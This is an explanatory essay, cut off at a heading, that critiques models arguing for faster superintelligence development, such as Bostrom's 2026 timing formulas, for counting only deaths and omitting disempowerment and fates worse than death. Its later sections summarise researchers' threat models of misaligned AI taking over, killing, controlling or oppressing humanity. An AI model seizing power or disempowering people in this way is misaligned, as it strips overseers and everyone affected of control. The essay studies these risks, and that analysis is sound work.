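# Harms other than death to people alive today in calculations of how fast to develop AI

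## The case for speed from living people's interests, and the harms it may omit

Superintelligence is AI that would far surpass people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree sharply about how fast they should go. Some approach the question by considering only the interests of people now alive. All of those people will die, most of disease or old age, unless medicine improves a great deal. Superintelligence might make those improvements possible, but it might also kill everyone. Those who reason this way compare the deaths that a delay would allow with the deaths that a disaster would cause, and they often conclude that developers should hurry.

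An AI disaster could also leave people alive but permanently without a say over anything important, under a tyranny that nobody can remove, or in severe suffering. A count of deaths omits these harms, and the omission could bias a calculation of how fast to develop AI.

### Whose interests count

The argument rests on the person-affecting view in ethics, which holds that a choice should be judged only by its effects on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. The philosopher Jan Narveson later said the main point of his 1967 paper was that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, but not to making happy people. On this view, a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have a child, however happy the child would have been, because the decision is worse for no one.

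In decisions about how fast to develop AI, the people who count are roughly those alive today. Faster or slower progress would change when couples meet and conceive, so different people would be born, and almost no one in the further future would exist at both speeds.

The rival position, the impersonal view, counts everyone who might ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) cautiously estimates that the galaxies in our neighbourhood could support 10^23 biological humans. Galaxies also last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, starting it ten million years late loses one per cent of it, and one extra percentage point of chance that it happens at all is worth about the same. On the impersonal view, speed therefore hardly matters, because one extra percentage point of safety justifies a delay of more than ten million years.

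In the same essay, Bostrom asked what follows for someone who holds the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only for what it does to actual lives. If nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the new technology, sudden extinction would take some 40 years from each person, a loss Bostrom placed in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If some people could live that long, they have an enormous amount to gain, but a catastrophe could prevent it, or they could die of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom concluded that someone who holds this view has to balance the two dangers and should put more emphasis on speed.

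Many people reject counting only the interests of people alive today. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that on a narrow version of this view, merely possible people do not count, whether they would be happy or miserable, which makes it hard to explain why we should not create miserable ones. Much of the suffering in a badly run future would fall on beings who do not yet exist, and a calculation limited to people now alive leaves it out. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for accelerating AI, as things stand, abhorrent. It is still useful to grant the restriction for the sake of argument, because it is the assumption most favourable to the case for speed, and any weakness that remains under it is worth knowing about.

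### The argument for speed

The idea predates the current race to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2015) wrote, "The person affecting perspective favors speed", because people alive now are likely to die within the century and advanced technology may save them. Grace added a qualification that later versions sometimes omit. Once people have a fair chance of very long lives some other way, the same view should make them afraid of catastrophe again, because they have more to lose from it and less to gain from haste.

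Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026) begins by disputing that the impersonal argument applies to AI at all. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a dead planet, but AI that destroyed humanity would presumably carry on and build its own civilisation, so intelligent life could still spread. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. In his view, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the universe would not lose 10^23 lives.

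For the eight billion people alive today, Barnett argues that the danger and the benefit of AI rise together. Nearly every story of how AI might exterminate humanity assumes AI of extraordinary ability. In one of them, it quickly invents molecular machinery as sophisticated as living cells, but AI that could do that could also cure ageing. Whether a delay would serve these people therefore depends on how much risk it removes and how many of them die while they wait.

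According to Barnett, a year's delay would be clearly worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay that lowered it by one point would not, since nearly a billion people whom better medicine might have saved would die in the meantime.

The arithmetic behind these verdicts is easy to reconstruct. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of risk is 80 million expected deaths, and ten points is 800 million. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to some 62 million a year and 620 million a decade. The first delay therefore accepts 62 million deaths to avoid 800 million expected deaths, and the second accepts 620 million to avoid 80 million. "Nearly a billion" looks high next to the current death rate. The second verdict holds without that figure, but it does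 assume that superintelligence would promptly save most of those who would otherwise die.

Barnett conceded in a forum comment that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Barnett also doubts that pausing would make AI safer, arguing that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through use.

Barnett asks whether the eight billion people alive today will be killed or go on living. This treats replacement as killing and leaves out other harms, but AI could take over the running of the world without killing the people in it. The symmetry also extends further than Barnett takes it, since medicine that could give people centuries of healthy life could also keep them alive for centuries in a world they would never have chosen.

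### Measuring how long and how well people live

Comparing such outcomes requires a measure on which survivors can differ. Health economists have one, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY. In Britain the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses it when it recommends which treatments the health service should fund. As POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains, it combines how long someone lives with how good their quality of life is during that time. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Quality Adjusted Life Year (QALY)*, one QALY is one year in perfect health, and a year in worse health gets a fraction between 0 and 1. That fraction is the quality weight. For example:

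- Ten years in full health: 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs.
- Ten years at a quality weight of 0.4: 10 × 0.4 = 4 QALYs.

There is no difference between the two people in a count of deaths, since both survive the ten years. In QALYs, the second person has lost six of the ten that they would have lost by dying at the start.

A weight of 0 marks a year no better than being dead, and some versions of the scale go below 0. A drawback here is that the weights largely reflect whether people can carry out daily activities and are free of pain and mental disturbance, so a healthy, calm and well-fed prisoner could score close to 1. Anyone who thinks the prisoner has lost much more than this score implies must either argue for a lower weight or count the loss of freedom separately.

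### Four ways a launch could turn out

For simplicity, we can treat superintelligence as arriving on a single date, the launch, when companies or governments deploy it at scale, although deployment would probably be gradual. Someone alive on that date faces four broad possibilities.

| Outcome | What happens to the person | Years left | Quality of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Gains much better medicine and keeps a say in how life goes | Possibly very many | High |
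| Death | Dies in the disaster | None | None to weigh |
| Survival without power | Lives on, with no influence over the main decisions, permanently | Few or very many | Anywhere from poor to comfortable |
| Survival in misery | Lives on in suffering so bad that the rest of life is worse than none | Few or very many | Below zero overall |

The last three rows are all catastrophes, if a catastrophe is any launch outcome that goes badly wrong for people now alive, whether or not it kills them. The third row is permanent disempowerment and the fourth is a fate worse than death. Which of these two applies depends on the total value of a person's remaining life to that person. Someone who loses all power and suffers badly for a year, but then has forty tolerable years, belongs in the third row. Different people could also belong in different rows after the same launch.

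The rows describe what happens to people, not who or what causes it. The two main causes are misaligned AI, which pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse, and people who misuse AI that does exactly what they tell it. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a broad scientific assessment, makes a similar distinction. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use means that someone intentionally causes harm with AI, while a malfunction means that a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* places a possible loss of control under malfunctions. It also lists a third category, systemic risks, which includes risks to human autonomy, so people might lose power without either misaligned AI or deliberate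 misuse.

A misaligned AI system, or a dictator with an obedient one, could produce any of the three bad outcomes in the table. A misaligned system might kill people because they are in the way, or fence them off and ignore them. A dictator might do either of those things, or torture opponents. The distinction matters for policy because the remedies differ. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger from misaligned systems but leave the danger from dictators, and might increase it.

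### Existential risk has never meant only extinction

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the term "existential risk" to many readers, already allowed for these outcomes. It sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), which gives six types. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones.

Bostrom's definition of a "terminal" risk covers more than death. It includes any risk that would leave its victims either annihilated or irreversibly crippled in a way that gives them far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples were death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a group. He likewise defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to cut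 down for good, and by a great deal, what it could become.

Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four classes, and only the first requires extinction. In a *bang*, a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into the technologically enhanced civilisation it might have become. In a *shriek*, such a civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, the civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value.

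In 2002, Bostrom listed AI outcomes among both the bangs and the shrieks. One bang is a badly programmed superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. One shriek is a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out mistaken goals. Another is a repressive world government, which a small group might form if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. Bostrom was thus already separating misaligned AI from misuse, and he thought the shrieks had substantial probability.

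This history shows that extinction and catastrophe are different things. It does not show that every catastrophe short of extinction would be bad for people now alive, because Bostrom was classifying losses to humanity's potential. A shriek might be quite comfortable for those living in it. Conversely, a Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years counts as endurable in Bostrom's scheme, since humanity could recover. Many of the people under it would not recover, and Bostrom noted that it could be terminal for them.

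The 2002 paper contains a version of the argument for speed. Bostrom observed that if a desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, since nearly all of them would be dead. Bostrom left open whether a desirable future should be defined this way.

Bostrom's 2003 essay repeats his definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic curtailment of intelligent life's potential. But the essay's passage on the interests of living people weighs only two dangers, old age and a "species-destroying catastrophe". Later arguments also leave out the second half of the definition. In Barnett's, the eight billion people alive today either die or live on, and the first model in Bostrom's 2026 paper treats an AI catastrophe as immediate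 death for everyone.

Counting death as the only harm can favour either speed or caution, depending on whether the other bad outcomes are entered as death or left out. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, split evenly between death and comfortable survival without power. If they enter the whole 20 per cent as death, they overstate the loss and make the case for caution look stronger than it is. If they enter only the 10 per cent chance of death, they treat permanent disempowerment as harmless, which favours speed. Misery is understated either way, because by definition it is worse for the person than dying.

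Two questions therefore remain open. How should survival without power and survival in misery count, compared with death, for the people who would live through them? And does leaving out these outcomes make the case for speed look stronger than it is?

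## How the calculation works when death is the only loss

The most detailed version of the argument for speed is Bostrom's 2026 working paper (version 1.0). Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die fairly soon without surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but if it works they gain many healthy years. They could also wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the more common one, Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, while nobody alive today is safe from death.

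### Launching now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years if nobody launches it, since life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

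The launch also has some chance, x, of killing everyone at once. It raises the average person's expected years if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even risk is therefore about 97 per cent. Even at a 90 per cent risk, the average person could expect 140 years of life from launching (a tenth of 1,400) and 40 from not launching. These are averages, and someone could accept the arithmetic and still think it monstrous to take such a risk.

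Bostrom then generalises the formula so that the death rates and the quality of life can vary:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

- x is the chance that the launch kills everyone.
- m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, here 1/40 or 2.5 per cent.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is the quality weight of a year of life before the launch.
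- q₁ is the quality weight of a year of life after a successful launch.

The formula works because someone whose yearly risk of death stays at m lives another 1/m years on average, so the rest of a person's life is worth q₀/m₀ QALYs without a launch and q₁/m₁ QALYs after a successful one. Launching is better when (1 − x)q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀.

The break-even risk would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent if life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, and to 99.7 per cent if it were ten times as good. The number of extra years matters much more. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, Bostrom finds a break-even risk of 33 per cent when quality of life stays the same and 67 per cent when it doubles.

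### Choosing when to launch

Developers could also wait until safety research has made a disaster less likely. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by the same proportion every year:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, t is the delay in years, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live this many years from today:

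E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the time that a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow a success. The best delay is the value of t that makes the total as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, an immediate launch is best.

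Suppose that the risk of dying in a launch is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year. Waiting for the first year lowers that risk by five percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during the year, but half of those who die would have died in an immediate launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

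The balance then shifts. A 10 per cent cut removes fewer points from a smaller risk, and a death before the launch costs more, because the launch would probably have saved that person. The formula gives the point where the two sides are equal:

t* = (1/0.1054) × ln[0.5 × 0.1304 / 0.0243] ≈ 9.4 years

By then the risk has fallen to about 18.6 per cent. The average person can expect about 910 years of life under this plan, compared with 700 if AI is launched immediately and 40 if it is never launched. About a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait.

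If some wait is worthwhile, the starting risk changes how long people should wait but not the risk they should accept at launch. That risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which does not depend on the starting risk, p₀. If the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 13.8 years. If it starts at 20 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is eight months. In both cases, the launch happens when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent.

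The longest delays come when safety improves at a middling rate. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, Bostrom's results are an immediate launch if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50 per cent. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. (One of the published results looks like a slip. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

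The assumption of a constant 2.5 per cent annual death rate overstates the harm of waiting. At that rate, 200 million of eight billion people would die each year, more than three times the real figure of about 62 million. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but real death rates are low now and will rise as today's population ages. A constant rate moves many of those later deaths into the first years of the delay. With a death rate of 1 per cent, the same formula gives a delay of about 17 years and a launch at a risk of about 8 per cent. The 9.4-year case is still a convenient baseline for isolating the effect of changing other assumptions.

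### Discounting and better lives

So far, the calculation has counted a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. People often care less about the distant future, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate. At a rate of 3 per cent, each year counts about 3 per cent less than the one before it.

Discounting future years greatly weakens the case for accepting huge risks. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes the future less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

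Better lives have the opposite effect. The table shows how these assumptions change the baseline case, in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The first four delays are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Discount rate | Quality of life after success | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same as now | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
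| 3% | Same as now | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| 3% | Twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| 3% | Ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32.4% |
| 3% | Unlimited | 3.6 years | 34.3% |

Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life would be much better afterwards, because impatient people want the improvement soon. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the baseline delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same.

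The last row of the table illustrates a result that Bostrom proves. One might expect that a large enough benefit would justify launching immediately at any risk short of certain death. It does not, so long as safety is improving. As q₁ grows without limit, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best approaches:

(m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Here ρ is the discount rate. This fraction is below 1 whenever r is above zero. A larger benefit makes dying before the launch worse, but it makes a failed launch worse in the same proportion. Someone who expected infinite happiness from superintelligence should therefore still wait as long as waiting improves their chances of getting it.

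Without discounting, this limit is 19.2 per cent in the baseline case, only slightly above the 18.6 per cent that people should accept for 1,400 years of ordinary quality. The original benefit is already so large compared with 40 years that making it infinite changes little.

Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year matters less the more years they have, which makes most delays somewhat longer.

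### A short pause before launch

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the system they intend to deploy. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it.

In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. It falls by 25 per cent over the next year, then by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that.

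Suppose that the system already exists and that launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk. If the third stage cuts the remaining risk by 5 per cent a year, the best pause in Bostrom's results is 1.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 26 per cent. Another year would remove only about 1.3 points of risk, while the deaths during that year would be a loss equivalent to about 1.8 points. If the risk starts at 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

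Developers might also be able to shorten the first phase. In one scenario, this phase would normally take five years, with the risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by 5 per cent a year. Bostrom finds it best to skip those five years entirely if possible and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on developers being willing and able to stop once they have the system.

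The pause should also be longer if medicine improves without superintelligence, as Katja Grace suggested in 2015. If death rates fell to their post-launch level at the start of the pause, it would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

If tests can show how dangerous a system is, using the results to decide when to launch is better than fixing a date in advance. Bostrom models a series of imperfect tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. Developers launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People benefit in both scenarios, but only if whoever decides when to launch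 is prepared to act on the results.

### How the formulas treat survivors

In each of these models, a launch can end in only two ways. After a success, people live for 1,400 years on average, and after a failure they die immediately. Failure enters the formula for E(t) only as a lower chance of getting the 1,400 years, so the formula leaves out the possibility that someone lives for another 60 years under the control of a misaligned system.

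The comparison with surgery also omits harms other than death. Surgeons warn patients about strokes and other complications that could leave them alive but badly disabled, and a patient who considered only the chance of dying would overlook much of what matters.

Bostrom's quality weights do not account for harms other than death from a failed launch. He assumes that both weights are positive, and q₁ describes life only after a successful launch. He sets q₁ as high as 10, far above the usual maximum of 1, and then considers what happens as it grows without limit. Success can therefore improve life without limit in this calculation, but the worst possible result of failure is death.

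The definition of the risk creates a further problem. Bostrom defines P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. In footnote 21, he adds that it could more generally be the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched.

Suppose a misaligned system is certain to kill half of humanity and keep the other half under its permanent control. Under the broader definition, P(doom) is 50 per cent. The formula treats the remaining 50 per cent as success, so it assigns the survivors 1,400 years at quality q₁, as though the launch had gone well for them.

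Bostrom relies on the same assumption when he writes that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned system might well not kill everyone. He cites work by Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt in footnote 22 to support the point about survival.

If misalignment is certain but each person has a 50 per cent chance of surviving it, P(doom) is 50 per cent. That is well under the break-even risk of 97 per cent, so the calculation favours launching. It does so for any chance of survival above about 3 per cent. But this assumes that the survivors have very long and good lives. If they lived only their ordinary 40 years, the average person could expect 20 years with the launch and 40 without it, so launching would be a bad choice.

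Footnote 22 supports only a claim about the chance that people survive, not one about the quality of their lives afterwards. Survivors might still do well, since a misaligned system that cared slightly about people, or needed few resources to keep them alive, could give them excellent medicine.

### Bostrom's limits on the paper

Bostrom restricts the paper to what he calls mundane considerations, meaning those that most educated people would understand and not find outlandish. He sets aside "arcane" ones, such as aliens, theology, digital minds with moral status, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

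Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one part of a more complicated view.

The paper does not recommend a policy. Bostrom notes that nobody controls the launch date, and that trying to delay it could backfire. A pause might come too early, move the work to less careful developers, or become permanent.

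The paper's restriction to mundane considerations does not explain why it omits harms to survivors. Slavery, imprisonment and torture are familiar, and none of them is on Bostrom's list of arcane subjects. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that "fates worse than death are hardly arcane," and added that the medical powers the paper assumes would also make it possible to inflict far worse fates than anyone can today. Another argued that the paper overlooks inescapable servitude, which might follow if powerful people made AI loyal to themselves.

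Bostrom mentions such dangers as possible results of a pause. He warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could increase the risk of a coup or a concentration of power, and that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule. These worries are reasonable, but a launch could also lead to a coup or totalitarian rule, and the formulas have no term for that.

### How other models define the loss

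Calculations of this kind commonly leave out harms other than death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, considers how much risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In its main model, the only risk from adopting advanced AI is that every human dies. Jones sets the value of being dead to zero. That isn't a problem in itself, since any scale needs a zero point, but the model has no outcome in which AI leaves people alive and worse off. The paper's introduction does mention that AI might leave humans behind instead of killing them.

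Jones reaches much more cautious results than Bostrom when AI only makes people richer, because extra wealth matters less the richer people are. Under one standard assumption about how quickly the value of extra wealth falls, 10 per cent annual growth justifies a risk of 4.9 per cent, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Longer lives are what justify large risks in both models, so it matters a great deal whether the extra years would be good.

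Like footnote 21, Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify more caution.

A timing model that D. Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, has almost the same structure as Bostrom's but considers the survival of humanity as a whole. The downside of waiting is the risk that something else wipes out humanity first. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the danger from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the danger is about 1 per cent. Bostrom's formula gives 18.6 per cent for the same rate of safety progress, because individuals die of old age and disease much faster than civilisations end. Binder also assumes that a misaligned system would cause human extinction.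 He leaves out the possibility of suffering on a vast scale to keep the model simple, but notes that it would be straightforward to add.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2025 presentation on the same subject by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, defines an existential catastrophe somewhat more broadly, as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. People can survive the second kind, but their lives together are worth about as much as if everyone had died. The definition does not distinguish a world of comfortable but powerless people from a success, and it has no separate category for a world so miserable that its total welfare is far below zero.

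## Who would survive a loss of human control, and how they would live

Bostrom's formulas assume that everyone who survives a launch benefits from it, and his footnote 22 relies on the claim that a misaligned AI system might leave many people alive. AI safety researchers have argued for years about how many people an AI takeover would kill, though most of them think it would be a disaster however many people it killed.

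### Why a takeover might kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) gives reasons why an AI system that is indifferent to people might kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it left them alone but surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them for ever. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell steeply once there were cars, and which survive because some people like them.

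The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the essay that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but that the chance was more like 50 per cent than 99. He thought indifference was a possible cause of death but not the most likely one, and he was more worried about wars between AI systems. Keeping people alive might delay a system's growth by a few days, which would matter very little to AI systems as a whole but could decide which of them wins. Weaker systems might also kill people during a takeover because they had no gentler way to be sure of winning.

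Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) tries to put numbers on all this. By a takeover, Greenblatt means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. If that happens, he expects about half of the people now alive to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He considers three causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
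| Industry grows so fast that it makes the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| AI systems actively want people dead | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| AI systems kill people in order to take or keep power | About 25% of people on average, if industry has not already killed everyone | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24 per cent, close to Greenblatt's overall figure. In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points and brings the total share of people expected to die to about half. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, and nearly all of these inputs are guesses.

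### How much AI systems would have to care

Deaths from industrial growth are the largest item in the table, and they depend on whether AI systems would give up a small share of their resources to prevent them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive, perhaps in shelters, would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that AI systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Christiano made a similar estimate in 2023. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment and on many things they barely care about.

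Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least this much motivation at about 85 per cent. They might care a little about people for their own sake, or expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation they meet later, to reward them for keeping people alive. He also gives a 15 to 20 per cent chance that a little motivation would not be enough, because the systems are in a hurry, are racing one another, or never get round to it. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the systems have a small motive and that it is enough to save most people from the expansion.

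Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long worked with Soares, argues that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth merely because doing so would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he considers one that surrounds the sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The gap would reduce the energy it collects by about 0.000000045 per cent. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault would not send you $77 just because you asked.

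A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made a related point by analogy with buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI system that slightly valued human survival might always prefer gaining another galaxy to keeping humans alive. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, in which the system gives up a tiny share of its resources however rich it becomes. He thinks people are often like this. Even someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

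Much of the disagreement about survival is over which kind of concern AI systems would have, which is hard to test on systems far weaker than the ones in question. Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at 85 per cent, while a reader of the copy on Redwood Research's website put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With the reader's estimate in place of Greenblatt's, the same reasoning implies that industrial growth would probably kill nearly everyone.

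Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI system could care about people and still treat them terribly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such a system to people who love nature but would happily get rid of its parasites. A system that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change it. It might keep people apart so they could not hurt each other, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

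They offer these as examples, not predictions. They mostly expect superintelligence to kill us. The most plausible exception they can think of is that it keeps records of people, which aliens later buy and use to run digital copies of them in a kind of zoo. They see little hope in people making themselves useful, because a superintelligence could design better workers and advisers.

During the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25 to about 35 per cent. *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, includes a bleaker reply from 2026. Levin thinks a takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and AI systems would then either lose or kill everyone to end the resistance. Levin's estimates imply that a takeover would kill about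 89 per cent of people on average.

Greenblatt's figure also includes harms other than death. He counts people as dead if AI systems have altered them without their consent and the change is at least as bad as death or turns them into someone very different. One example is rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. He also counts people whose brains AI systems have scanned and run as computer programs, if those people would object on reflection. Some of the "dead" half could therefore be alive and suffering. A calculation with a separate entry for fates worse than death would need to subtract those people from the death figure to avoid counting them twice.

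### Comfortable but powerless

Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that the most likely result of the current path is that people live well but permanently lose control of their future. Farm animals suffer because farmers use them and mistreating them lowers the cost. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would not have this reason to mistreat them.

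A superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep people alive, so the argument that they would survive depends on AI systems caring about them at least slightly. Nesov thinks they might, because they learn from human writing and because developers make some effort to give them good values. He compares this to how we would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. Once a superintelligence had set aside some matter and energy for people, it could easily provide excellent medicine and good government, since these mostly require knowledge.

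Nesov expects humanity to lose all but a tiny sliver of the roughly four billion galaxies that, by his count, a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. He guesses that there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant share of the universe, and a 1 per cent chance of a future seriously at odds with what people want. That leaves about 77 per cent for comfortable disempowerment.

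One commenter objected that this outcome requires AI systems to value people within a narrow range, since systems that valued people slightly less would let them die out and systems that valued them slightly more would share power. But on Greenblatt's figures the range is wide. Keeping people alive might take a billionth of the available resources, while giving them a real share of power might take a tenth or a half.

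Others pointed out that many people care about endangered species and indigenous peoples, but often not enough to protect them. Nesov replied that people often lack the resources to solve every such problem, whereas a superintelligence would easily have enough to save humanity. He accepted that AI systems would have to care about humanity early, before they had used up the Earth.

Nesov also conceded that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. This, he wrote, "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity." On the person-affecting view, that outcome amounts to everyone's death. Nesov's odds are about the future of humanity, so his 77 per cent may include futures that nobody alive today would see.

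### Disempowerment by force

Other writers use the word "disempowerment" for something much worse. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has four premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, someone will, because the incentives are strong and coordination is difficult.
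3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many different groups may build powerful systems.
4. Misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals.

In a discussion of the argument, Dung accepted that its conclusion could have a milder sense, in which AI systems end up with the power but might still compromise with people. Dung meant the harsher sense, in which people face extinction or perpetual oppression.

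The difference matters most for the fourth premise. An AI system that seeks power has a reason to take control, but not necessarily a reason to oppress or kill people. In economists' standard models of war, rivals usually do better by bargaining, even if their goals are completely different, because both sides lose something by fighting. However, people could not easily trust a bargain with AI systems that kept getting stronger, since nothing would stop the systems from breaking it later. The four premises therefore support the milder conclusion better than the harsher one.

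### Losing control gradually

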